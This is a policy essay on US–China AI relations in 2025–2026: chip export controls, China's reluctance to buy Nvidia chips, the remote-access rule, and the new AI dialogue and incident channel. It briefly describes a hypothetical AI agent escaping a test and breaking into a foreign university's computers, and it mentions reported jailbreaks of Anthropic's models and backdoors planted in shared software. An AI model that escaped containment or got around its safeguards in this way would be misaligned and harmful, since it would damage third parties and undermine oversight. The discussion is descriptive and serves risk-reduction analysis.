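Beijing had complained about chip controls for almost three years, but on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced the return of H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. The regulator said that experts had revealed tracking and remote-shutdown functions in Nvidia's products. Nvidia denied that its chips contained "backdoors", and the regulator published no technical evidence.

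The suspicion had a basis in American politics. Members of Congress had proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require makers of advanced chips to include ways to detect whether the chips had been diverted to a forbidden country. The bill is meant to catch smugglers, but a Chinese buyer could reasonably see such a feature as a tracking device under foreign control.

In August, news organisations reported that Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had insulted senior Chinese officials and hardened their position. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April to about $50 million in the quarter ending in October.

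The H200 also sold poorly in China. Just before its approval, Huang had said he was unsure China would accept it. A Commerce Department official told Congress in February 2026 that Nvidia had sold none there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, reportedly including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing had still not formally approved imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026).

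The first deliveries had taken place by July, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that exports had been "minimal". Even small sales worried opponents, and FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) called them a serious risk. FDD is a Washington research institute where Pottinger chairs the China programme. Beijing later let a few technology companies buy capped quantities, according to The Korea Times. In November Bessent described "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" in an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence.

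### Why Beijing refused what it had asked for

Chinese companies still wanted American chips. When H20 sales were about to resume in July 2025, two sources told Reuters that buyers were scrambling to place orders. Feith cites public statements by leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek that a lack of advanced chips holds them back. The reluctance came from the Chinese government, so the small number of orders is a poor guide to what Chinese developers want. American licensing conditions probably reduced orders as well.

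The government's pursuit of self-reliance explains most of what it did. When a Chinese company buys Nvidia chips, Huawei loses a sale and engineers who would otherwise have improved its software. The market research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 percent of the country's AI server market in 2026, with the foreign share falling to 21 percent from 34 percent in 2025, The Korea Times reported. The reported request for high-bandwidth memory also fits this goal, since imported memory helps Chinese chipmakers, while imported finished chips compete with their products.

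Beijing has accepted a serious shortage of advanced AI chips now for the sake of independence later. Feith cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American research group, that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Feith favours strict controls, and the estimate supports his case, but China would still face a shortage if Huawei produced several times more than that. Allowing capped purchases of the H200 looks like an attempt to relieve the worst of the shortage without giving the market back to Nvidia.

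Chinese distrust of Nvidia's chips could mean fear of the chips themselves or fear of losing the supply. If Chinese officials believed that Washington could switch the chips off, they probably would not have let their largest technology companies buy any. The fear of losing supply is better founded, because Washington blocked sales of the H20 in April and allowed them again in July, and a company that plans a data centre around a chip needs to know that it can buy more the next year. This fear leads to the same policy as a desire for self-reliance, so the two motives are hard to tell apart.

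China may also have been bargaining for better chips. Feith suggests that some people in Beijing may have been holding out for the Blackwell. Huang said that China would not accept degraded chips, but as a seller of better chips he had an interest in American officials believing this. Chinese spokesmen gave little sign of what offer China would accept. Asked in December 2025 about buying AMD's licensed chips, one said only that China hoped the United States would keep supply chains "stable and unimpeded". One might expect a government that wanted the Blackwell to press for it more directly as the offers improved, though China could have done so in private.

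Some Chinese companies also already had access to better chips than the H200. Feith cites estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China through 2025. The middle estimate, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of the country's total computing power. A gap in American rules also appears to have let Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia buy Blackwells until BIS clarified the rules on 31 May 2026. Other companies rented Blackwells in foreign data centres. These substitutes made the H200 less valuable to them. If the substitutes matter much, requests for H200s should rise now that Washington has begun to restrict remote access, whereas a policy of self-reliance would keep purchases low.

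Relief from export controls has little bargaining value if China refuses it, as in the earlier worked example where China valued full relief at 1 instead of 5. The affiliates rule, by contrast, threatened many Chinese companies, including ones that had nothing to do with AI, and Beijing gave up a powerful measure of its own to have the rule suspended. China thus bargained hard to stop a new restriction but showed little interest in buying the chips that an older one had kept out.

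### No concession on AI risk

AI safety does not appear in the published terms of any of these exchanges. The Geneva and Stockholm statements do not mention AI, and neither does the White House fact sheet on Busan. In China's official account of the Busan meeting, Xi names AI, alongside money laundering and infectious diseases, among several fields with good prospects for cooperation, but the account includes no commitment on AI.

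Both governments used security arguments about AI to justify export restrictions. The United States cited Chinese supercomputers when it restricted the H20 chip, and China cited military AI when it expanded its rare-earth controls. Feith cites Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as a warning of how powerful AI-assisted hacking may become, and concludes that the United States should keep its chips from China. The published record contains no proposal that China test its models, report incidents or limit a dangerous use of AI in return for chips. The negotiators were trade and finance officials whose urgent problems were tariffs, magnets and soybeans.

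The two governments traded access to chips in 2025, but not for any reduction in AI risk. There was therefore no test of whether China would have accepted the "chips for safety" bargain that reportedly failed in 2024. The Biden administration had refused in May 2024 to negotiate over technology protection, but the Trump administration abandoned that policy within six months of taking office. The H20 licences of August 2025 led to no official AI dialogue that year, which is evidence against the idea that easing export controls would be enough to bring China back to talks on AI risk.

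Washington also traded away some of the chips it might have offered in exchange for cooperation on AI safety. It had promised the H20 for magnets and the H200 for a share of revenue, and Beijing had then shown that it didn't much want either. To trade chips for an agreement on AI risk in 2026, American officials would have needed a chip that China still wanted and Washington was willing to sell. China probably still wanted the Blackwell, but Trump had ruled out selling it.

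## How the 2026 AI dialogue was kept apart from chip controls

Nothing in the published record suggests that Washington offered China chips in exchange for cooperation when the two governments resumed discussing AI risk in 2026. Trump and Xi agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue on AI at their May summit in Beijing. The summit also led to a Board of Trade, a joint body for negotiating tariff cuts, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

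Trade relations got worse over the summer. On 5 August China retaliated against a series of US restrictions on Chinese companies by tightening its export controls on drones and their key components, opening a national security review of imported printers and copiers, and putting six American entities on its countermeasure list, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026). On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still discussed AI in New York. New US restrictions evidently did not always rule out talks about AI risk.

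### AI talks inside the trade talks

China's Commerce Ministry called the New York meeting the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The mechanism is the series of meetings between He and Bessent that had produced the tariff truces. This was its eighth round, which also covered tariff cuts, the new trade and investment bodies, and an extension of the truce.

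US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, who attended, said that export controls did not come up in the AI talks, The Korea Times reported. He also told CNBC that in that week's trade talks the American side had taken "off the table" all export controls "that are national security issues".

The two descriptions are compatible, because the Commerce Ministry described who met and under what arrangement, while Greer described what they discussed. Using the trade mechanism was practical because He Lifeng and Bessent already met regularly, had authority from their presidents and could add AI to a meeting that was already planned. The round produced a weak package, as most summits do.

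Before the 2024 Geneva talks, the Americans had also ruled out discussing export controls, but the Chinese delegation protested anyway. If Greer's account is right, the main change in 2026 was on the Chinese side. This is more striking because the Commerce Ministry, which can offer rare-earth licences, was apparently absent from Geneva but closely involved in 2026. Officials who could have arranged a trade of chips for safety measures were now taking part, but apparently nobody proposed one.

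Greer spoke only for the American side, and his phrase about national security lets Washington decide which controls qualify. In 2025, American officials defended the restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip on security grounds, then traded it away within months. The consultant Paul Triolo thought Beijing had probably used the week to seek assurances about future controls, which its officials could have done outside the AI talks.

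Because the dialogue is part of the trade mechanism, the AI talks would lose their venue if the trade truce collapsed and China cancelled the next round of consultations, even if nobody in Beijing had decided to end them. China could also cancel a round deliberately to suspend the dialogue without announcing a condition.

### Two accounts of the September agreement

Xi's state visit to Washington followed the New York talks, and the two governments published their results on 25 and 26 September. The table compares the White House fact sheet, as reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), with the Chinese version in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

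| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | Dialogue on AI |
| Purpose | Meetings on the "risks and benefits" of SI | An exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel" | A communication channel |
| Export controls | No direct mention | Not among the eight results |

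After the Geneva talks, each government's published account included a complaint that the other's left out. The two governments' 2026 accounts nearly match. They differ mainly in the name they use, although the White House said both sides had agreed on "super intelligence".

China still raised the subject of technology that week. After the summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should not "adopt a defensive posture towards each other" in AI. This complaint was much milder than the 2024 one about "restrictions and repression", and it was not in the list of results.

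The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts told CBS that the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

#### What the incident channel lacks

Berkowitz reports that Bessent concentrated on the incident channel in New York, so China agreed to an American priority without any published concession on chips. It is unclear which incidents would justify a message or how much each government would have to disclose. As of mid-November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

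If an American developer discovered that one of its AI agents had escaped a test and broken into computers at a Chinese university, a warning would let Chinese engineers contain the damage and let Beijing know that the attack was an accident. Without an agreed threshold for reporting, American officials might decide that the case was too small to report, or spend days arguing over which agency should report it. Meanwhile, the university might find the intrusion itself and assume that an intelligence service was responsible. A channel without duty officers or rules would be least useful in the first hours, when the danger is greatest.

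The channel was probably not yet working in November. Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to establish it, and Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) said he hoped to build it with China.

### Why Beijing left chips out

Kyle Chan, a Chinese technology specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the South China Morning Post that the silence on export controls was "especially strange", since Xi had raised them regularly with President Biden. Chan attributed the silence mainly to China's growing confidence in its own chip industry. China's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips supports his explanation.

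But Chinese companies did not have to rely on domestic chips alone. The Institute for Progress forecast that by the end of 2027 rented capacity in foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power, and smuggled chips another 7 percent, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Beijing may have been calm about the existing controls partly because its companies had found ways around them.

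The trade truce gave China another reason for restraint. It protected Chinese exporters from much higher tariffs, and pressing Washington on a subject it had declared closed would have endangered the extension then under discussion, for little likely gain. Triolo added that powerful American groups that want tighter controls and powerful Chinese groups that want self-reliance both oppose concessions. He concluded that neither government would admit to progress on export controls. If he is right, the two governments may have discussed the controls privately even though the published accounts don't mention it.

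China was also worried about possible new controls. One bill in Congress, the Match Act, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to align their sales of chipmaking equipment more closely with American rules. Senators had added it to the annual defence bill, which improved its chances of becoming law. Chinese negotiators could work quietly to prevent new controls, but publicly demanding that the US lift existing ones might have strengthened their opponents in Congress.

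Chinese leaders may also have wanted the dialogue for its own sake. If they fear an AI accident or a misread cyberattack, an incident channel benefits them whatever chips they can buy, and the United States doesn't need to offer concessions to get them to accept it. They may have become more worried since 2024, when Jake Sullivan found them less concerned than the Americans, but their consent is only weak evidence of this, because a channel without any rules commits them to almost nothing.

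Washington introduced a new restriction in November, and each of these explanations implies a different Chinese response. If China was confident in its own chips, it should hardly react. If the truce explained the silence, Beijing should complain loudly but not retaliate for as long as the truce seemed worth saving. If Chinese officials had kept quiet to prevent new controls, the restriction would remove their reason for silence and make retaliation more likely. If they wanted the dialogue for its own sake, it should continue regardless.

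### The remote-access rule

For years, American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips but did little to stop them from renting the same chips in another country. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, had advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its regulations, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as a significant exception to that advice. BIS had earlier pushed for a law to extend its authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had this power.

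BIS dated its press release 15 November. It filed the rule on 16 November, and the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Xi received Trump in Shenzhen, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule applies when a data centre anywhere in the world provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power, to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about the maximum computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

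Suppose a data centre in Japan wants to buy 1,000 H200s and rent them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. The subsidiary counts as Chinese because its parent is based in China, and 1,000 chips exceed the limit. A supplier that knows the plan needs an American licence before delivering the chips. Splitting the chips between two linked sites would not avoid the requirement, because officials would count them together. Nor would renting through an intermediary, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers a Japanese company that uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

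Different companies have different duties under the rule:

| Company | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Supplier of chips or servers | Obtain a licence if it knows, or thinks it highly probable, that the chips will serve a restricted customer above the limit; ask about the data centre's customers |
| Data centre planning to serve such a customer | Obtain a licence, even for chips it already owns |
| Data centre already doing so | Obtain a licence within 90 days to continue |
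| Buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Receive chips only under licence, unless it has a US headquarters |

If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, officials will presume that its supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. Chinese companies can therefore keep renting chips abroad for some ordinary business, but not to train large models at scale.

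The timetable leaves room for bargaining. Existing providers have until about 17 February 2027 to obtain their licences, more than a month after the trade truce expires. The public can comment until mid-January, after which BIS could revise the rule. American officials could present a softer rule as a response to industry, and China could treat it as relief.

BIS (2026) took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale read this as a sign of disagreement within the government. It also means that the Treasury, which was leading the AI dialogue, helped write the new chip controls. On 10 November, Bessent had said that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation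 and competition* (2026). His department's rule came out within a week. Bessent thus dealt with both subjects himself but treated them as separate.

### China's threat and the terms of the truce

State media had begun to link the AI dialogue to chip controls again before the rule appeared. On 12 November, China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) responded to Bessent's speech by accusing the United States of promoting AI cooperation while restricting high-technology exports to China. The accusation was only a protest, since the editorial still called for more dialogue.

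The Commerce Ministry responded to the rule itself on 17 November, accusing Washington of abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, Global Times reported. It promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", but did not specify them or set a deadline.

The ministry also said that the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents. Bloomberg, in the Straits Times article on chip retaliation, described this as a coded reference to the trade truce. The reported statement does not mention the AI dialogue. China threatened to respond to the chip rule through trade, where it could withhold magnets and minerals, but did not threaten to end the risk talks. *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, another Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, still said the chip dispute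 might affect the coming AI dialogue.

### Shenzhen and human control of military AI

Xi met Trump at the airport on 18 November, something he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, Ng reported. Their formal meeting the next day lasted about an hour. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi also said the two countries should manage disagreements they could not resolve immediately and keep them from escalating, which Bloomberg interpreted as a veiled reference to the new American measures. The economist Alicia García Herrero told Bloomberg that Beijing saw divisions within the administration behind the new controls, and so had an incentive to preserve its relationship with the president.

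A day later, on 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", AsiaOne reported. He also said competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement. As in the New York talks, an American official presented risk reduction and chip controls as separate matters.

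Bessent's remarks are the main public evidence for the agreement. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xinhua quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's account but much less specific, since it could refer to chatbots as well as weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, says the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account names no limits on military systems.

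Bessent's own wording also varied, from "any military decisions" at first to major military actions later. A rule for every decision would affect an air-defence system that fires automatically at incoming rockets, because a person may not have time to approve each shot. A rule for major operations might only require a commander to approve the campaign, not each shot. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

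The Lima statement of 2024 covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing. The Shenzhen understanding would go further if it is as Bessent described it, but China could deny having accepted it. Trump said after the meeting that he and Xi both wanted regulations on AI, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But at the same gathering in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported.

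Even with these doubts, the timing is some evidence that China did not make cooperation on AI risk conditional on chips. China promised more cooperation on AI the day the remote-access rule took effect, and no published account mentions relief in return. The promise was vague and committed China to little, but a government that wanted to set such a condition could easily have left it out.

### Did the November round take place?

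It is unclear whether officials held the round of the AI dialogue due in November. In his speech on 10 November, Bessent only announced plans. He said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which could mean that American officials intended to hold the round at the summit or only to prepare for it there.

On 21 November, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, said that the two sides had confirmed a round for 27 November and were preparing it under the trade mechanism, with several exchanges on the agenda and participants. The report named no source for the date. If the report is right, officials were doing the preparation that had been missing before Geneva. Three days later, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, suggested that the next subject should be what developers must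 do before they release a system. A caption with the article still gave the date of the next dialogue only as November.

There is no known report from either government or the press that the round took place on 27 November or any other day that month. There is also no known announcement that either side postponed or cancelled it. Officials may have met without publicity, or a report may not have circulated widely.

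China did publicise other talks with the United States that month. Officials from both countries discussed farm trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the Commerce Ministry announced the talks the next day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. The two militaries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss safety at sea and in the air, and agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). The chip rule therefore did not lead China to freeze contact with Washington in general.

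A ministry that publicises a working group on farm products would probably publicise one on AI too, so the lack of news about AI is some reason to suspect that the round slipped. Even if it did, that would not show that China had delayed it over chips. The Americans may have needed more time, or the two sides may have preferred to wait for the presidents' next meeting in December. United Daily News gave the agreed deadline as the fourth quarter, not November, in which case a December meeting would be on time.

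### Restraint up to early December

China's clearest opportunity to retaliate came a week after the rule. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons, to the United States was about to expire. Beijing could have let the ban return without announcing anything new. Instead, the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension on 24 November to 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research institution, told VOA that the new expiry date roughly matched the end of the tariff deal. She also noted that China kept its general licensing requirements and its ban on exports for American military use.

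Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, told Bloomberg that Beijing recognised that American agencies had "different practices" and was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. He added that China had many options and that its response would depend on how much the rule hurt Chinese companies. The rule's effect was still hard to measure because licences for existing data-centre customers were not required until February.

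Other disputes then made it harder to tell what China was reacting to. On 25 November Washington proposed 20 percent tariffs on Chinese goods and warned that it could double them. China's Commerce Ministry reserved the right to take "necessary measures", according to The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs* (2026). On 30 November Beijing placed export controls on certain advanced robots and their components, citing national security. These controls apply worldwide, and China did not present them as a response to the chip rule, but they might still give it something to concede in later negotiations.

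The ministry criticized the remote-access restrictions again on 1 December, saying they aimed to suppress China's AI development, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. As of early December, it had not announced a countermeasure that it linked to the rule.

This record best fits the explanation that Beijing wanted to preserve the trade truce. It complained loudly but held back from retaliating, with the next Trump–Xi meeting due in mid-December and the truce due to expire in January. Confidence in domestic chips may explain why China tolerated the older controls, but it does not explain two angry statements in two weeks about rented foreign chips. Fear of further controls could also explain the restraint, if Chinese officials believed that retaliation would provoke them. The November round is the main evidence of whether Beijing values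 the AI dialogue for its own sake, and too little is known about that round to judge.

### A different arrangement with the Netherlands

A Dutch–Chinese statement of November 2026 covered both military AI and dialogue on export controls. China was thus willing to put the two subjects in one document, though that same month it kept them apart in its published accounts of talks with Washington.

The Netherlands matters to China because of ASML. The Match Act could further restrict ASML's sales, so Beijing has good reason to keep discussing them with The Hague. Greer had ruled out negotiating over security controls in September, but the Dutch had included a dialogue on export controls in a statement with China.

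A promise to discuss export controls does not ease them, and including two subjects in one statement does not make progress on one depend on the other. Still, the comparison suggests that China has no general rule about whether to discuss military AI and export controls together. In September the United States had refused to discuss its security controls, and a Chinese demand to link them to the AI dialogue would have endangered an agreement that both governments wanted.

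## Which kinds of technology access lower AI risk and which raise it

In its documents on AI governance, China asks other countries to remove technology barriers but does not specify which ones. The effect on AI risk depends heavily on the kind of technology. A large shipment of chips could be used to train a medical model or to help an army plan attacks, whereas a shared form for reporting accidents is of little use to an army. If the United States wanted to offer China access in return for cooperation on risk, it could choose among several kinds. Some of them might make the United States safer even if China gave nothing back.

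### What can go wrong when rivals cooperate

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes four ways joint work on AI safety can backfire. Cooperation may make AI more capable everywhere, as happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers and improves performance as well as safety. It may help a rival catch up, which worries the leading country most. It may expose secrets, because researchers who study how AI could attack a country's networks need detailed knowledge of those networks. It may also let a hostile partner do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

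They applied these criteria to four fields and judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company says it used to train a model. Inspectors might notice a data centre's security measures, but they need not learn anything new about the model. Protocols mostly record what all the participants already know. By contrast, infrastructure such as a pool of computing power can serve almost any purpose, and some evaluations rely on sensitive techniques.

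This assessment rests on the reasoned judgement of 22 researchers, none of whom lists a Chinese institution, rather than on measurements of actual leaks. They left assessing the benefits of each field to later work. A negotiator also needs to know whether the supplier can withdraw access if the other side breaks its commitments.

| Kind of access | What the recipient can do | Risk it lowers | Risk it raises | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
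|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Train and run large models | Possibly, the growth of a chip supply beyond outside influence | Dangerous or military AI arrives sooner | Future sales only |
| Rented computing power | Do the same on someone else's machines | Lack of capacity for safety tests | The same as for chips, while the rental lasts | Yes, quickly |
| Open model weights | Run, study and alter a model | Dependence on a foreign service; flaws that outsiders cannot find | Misuse after someone removes the safeguards | No |
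| Evaluation tools and test results | Test a model or rely on another country's test | Dangers that nobody has noticed | Leaked ways to improve performance; false confidence | Future versions only |
| Safety research | Build more controllable models | Accidents and loss of control | Better models for a rival's army | No |
| Training for regulators | Question suppliers and enforce rules | Unsafe products | Censorship skills; reliance on one supplier's methods | Future courses only |
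| Incident warnings | Contain harm and check similar systems | Spreading damage; mistaken retaliation | Attacks on flaws that nobody has repaired | Future warnings only |

### Chips and rented computing power

Export controls on chips rest on the assumption that officials can check how a buyer uses chips after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls don't give officials any of these abilities. A licence for civilian use therefore depends heavily on the buyer's promise to use the chips that way.

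When a company rents chips, the provider keeps the machines, can close the account within hours, and can see how many chips the customer is using, though not necessarily for what. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 gives Washington another means of control because it also covers chips that a foreign data centre already owns. Washington therefore has more influence over a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia than over one it has bought and installed in China.

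Licensed rental would be easier to reverse than chip sales, and in that respect a safer concession. But that also makes it less attractive to Beijing, which saw Washington block a chip in April and allow it again in July.

Bucknall and colleagues discuss another option, a computing cluster that several countries build together for safety research. It could also be used to test verification tools. A participant could still misuse the cluster, but its partners would be more likely to notice than if it used its own machines.

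### The safety dispute over chip sales

Opponents of easing export controls argue that the American lead gives developers time to be cautious. Taking two months to fix a dangerous model would erase a one-month lead but not a one-year lead. On this view, every large sale of chips to China shortens that time.

China's low chip production supports the claim that H200 sales would matter. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites estimates that Chinese companies such as Huawei had production capacity equal to 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and will have 2.2 percent in 2027. It describes the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C. H200 sales would therefore mainly give China many more chips rather than much better ones.

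It is less certain that a lead makes anyone careful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites reporting that, while the United States was ahead, technology lobbyists in Washington fought regulation by arguing that strict safety rules would hand the advantage to China. Being behind evidently did not make China more cautious either, since its government retreated from stricter proposals amid discussion that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. KPBS reported that American AI companies called in September 2026 for a global agreement to slow the most advanced development, and that the call was poorly received in China. The companies presumably did not think their lead gave them enough room to slow down alone.

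However, a US lead in AI may help diplomacy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks President Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more leeway to approve AI talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If so, technology sales that closed the gap could make Washington less willing to talk.

People who favour easing export controls argue that the controls cannot preserve the US lead for long. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* finds that export controls have historically had limited success in stopping technology from spreading in the long run. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) concludes that the controls raised costs and uncertainty for Chinese developers, who adapted by using chips that complied with the rules, better software and models that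 needed less computing power.

The gap between American and Chinese models shrank while the chip controls were in force. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmark scores by about 15 percent early in 2026, 9 percent in May and 3 percent after DeepSeek released a new model in September. Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions, and scores tend to bunch together as models approach the maximum, so the real gap may be wider. The figures also don't show that chips have stopped mattering, because Chinese companies had used smuggled and rented American chips, and American officials accuse some of them of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

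Denying China finished chips could also raise AI risk in the long term by pushing it to build its own supply chain. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends tracking AI hardware and keeping its supply chain concentrated, so that governments could still restrain AI development if they judged it necessary. A complete Chinese supply chain would put much of the world's hardware outside any such arrangement unless Beijing joined it. This is a reason to sell China finished chips, which keep it dependent on foreign suppliers, and to withhold chipmaking machines and memory, which would help it become independent sooner. Beijing reportedly preferred the opposite in 2025, seeking memory and discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20 chips.

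The claim that denying China technology removes its reason to cooperate has weaker support. China accepted the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the 2026 AI dialogue while most export controls were in place, and the return of H20 sales in 2025 did not lead to talks on AI risk.

Much of the dispute depends on when the worst dangers arrive. If they arrive by about 2028, China's small production capacity is a strong reason not to sell it chips. If they come much later, an independent Chinese chip supply may matter more than a temporary American lead. Trump has suggested that the United States could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The delay would limit the immediate risk, but a promise of older chips years from now gives China little reason to cooperate today.

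Chips are a poor offer for a negotiator who wants to reduce risk soon. They would make Chinese AI more capable almost immediately, while the benefit of keeping China dependent on them would come only if China kept buying them.

### Open model weights

Users can run and adapt an open-weight model, study how it works, and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. China is a leading supplier of these models, so Beijing, usually the side seeking access to technology, could withhold it.

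Many leading Chinese models have open weights, so the 3 percent figure also roughly indicates how closely open models follow closed ones. It does not measure specific dangerous abilities, such as hacking. But if open models generally follow closed ones within months, governments have only those months to prepare for each new dangerous ability.

Safeguards fail in closed models too. In 2026 the US government sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before supplying its Mythos or Fable models to any foreign person, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Reports suggest the trigger was a way around the models' safeguards that exposed their ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled, it could cut off users and repair the safeguards. If the weights had been public, existing copies would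 have kept working. If leading Chinese models are indeed easier to jailbreak, the models that are hardest to recall also have weaker safeguards.

The same episode illustrates the main argument for open weights, which is that foreign users can lose access to a hosted model through no fault of their own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. This could happen, for example, because independent researchers cannot examine a closed model's workings and have to trust its developer.

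In November 2026 the United States formally dropped its unenforced export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The government can still restrict individual models, as it did with Anthropic's, but only while someone controls the copies. For open models, the last useful safety check comes before release, so China's proposed guidelines for open-source AI would matter most at that stage.

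### Test methods and safety research

Good testers develop elicitation techniques to draw out a model's best performance, because careless testing can miss a dangerous ability that a skilled user would find. Bucknall and colleagues warn that these techniques can also help a rival build better models. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" greatly improved models' results on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their products. A precise test for a dangerous ability also lets anyone trying to develop that ability measure their progress.

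Some AI safety tests are much safer to share than others. A government can share the software that runs tests and records their results without revealing its best techniques. Tests for hacking ability may require military secrets, but tests for false or biased content do not. Sharing test results can help an importing country decide whether to allow a model, which is the purpose of mutual recognition, but results for an unreleased model would reveal its developer's progress to a rival. Results can also mislead, since a model may score well because the questions were in its training data.

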